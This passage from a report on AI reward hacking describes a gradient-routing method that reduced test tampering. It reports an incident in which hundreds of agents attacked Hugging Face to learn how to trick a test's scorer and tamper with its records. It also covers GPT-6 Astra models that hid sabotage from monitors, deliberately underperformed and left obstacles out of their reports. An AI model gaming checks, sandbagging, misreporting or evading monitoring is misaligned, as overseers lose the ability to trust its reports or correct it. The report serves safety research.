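Because flagged answers keep their reward, the model gains nothing by switching to a kind of tampering that the monitor misses. During training it still replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Once the researchers switched off the second group of neurons, tampering of every kind fell almost to zero. When they tested the model without any opportunity to cheat, it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before. Adding and removing the extra neurons wasn't enough by itself, since the final model still hacked in about 22% of cases when training updated both groups on every answer.

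Gradient routing reduces the propensity to tamper but does not change the incentive. The learning rule still rewards tampering throughout training, and the method depends on the second group absorbing what the model learns from tampering. If a company kept training the finished model on the same rewards without gradient routing, those rewards would favour tampering again.

The evidence also comes mostly from models much smaller than the strongest current ones. The largest model in the reinforcement learning experiments had 8 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded examples instead, and it never hacked afterwards, even when prompts encouraged it. The model in the puzzle experiment already used every kind of cheat occasionally, so that experiment doesn't show what happens when a more capable model discovers a new one.

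### Rate, severity and detectability

A model can tamper less often than its predecessor and still cause more harm, because a single case may be more serious or harder to notice. In one serious case in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

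About 700 agents joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the motive they wrote down most often was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents had already found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. The prospect of detection gave them a reason to interfere with the scorer and with the records of what they had done, and didn't make them return to honest work.

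Most of the activity in the incident came from an unreleased internal model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from the incident how common such behaviour is, but an average rate over thousands of short tasks would be little help in predicting how far a persistent group of agents might go to protect its score.

Misbehavior can also become harder to detect while its measured rate falls. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. These tests mostly measure what the model can do when instructed, and OpenAI says that overall Astra breaks safety and security restrictions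 less often than its predecessor. Still, Transformer quotes a member of OpenAI's monitoring staff who was very worried that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked.

The trend continued in the next release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the newer model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Omitting a known obstacle can be a mild form of tampering if the user rates the work based on the report.

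Undetected tampering can rise even when the detected rate falls. Suppose a model tampers in 4% of its tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the cases. The developer sees tampering in 3.2% of tasks and misses it in 0.8%. If the next model tampers in only 2% of its tasks but the monitor catches 40% of the cases, the developer sees tampering in 0.8% of tasks and misses it in 1.2%. The detected rate has fallen by three quarters and the true rate by half, but the undetected rate has risen by half.

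OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publishing it. In the change log, OpenAI wrote that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

METR had anticipated this problem in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR partly credited this openness to OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, since such training would pressure a model to hide its intentions. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR wrote, it might become more worried, because they could have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require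 deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't normally get when they test a model before release.
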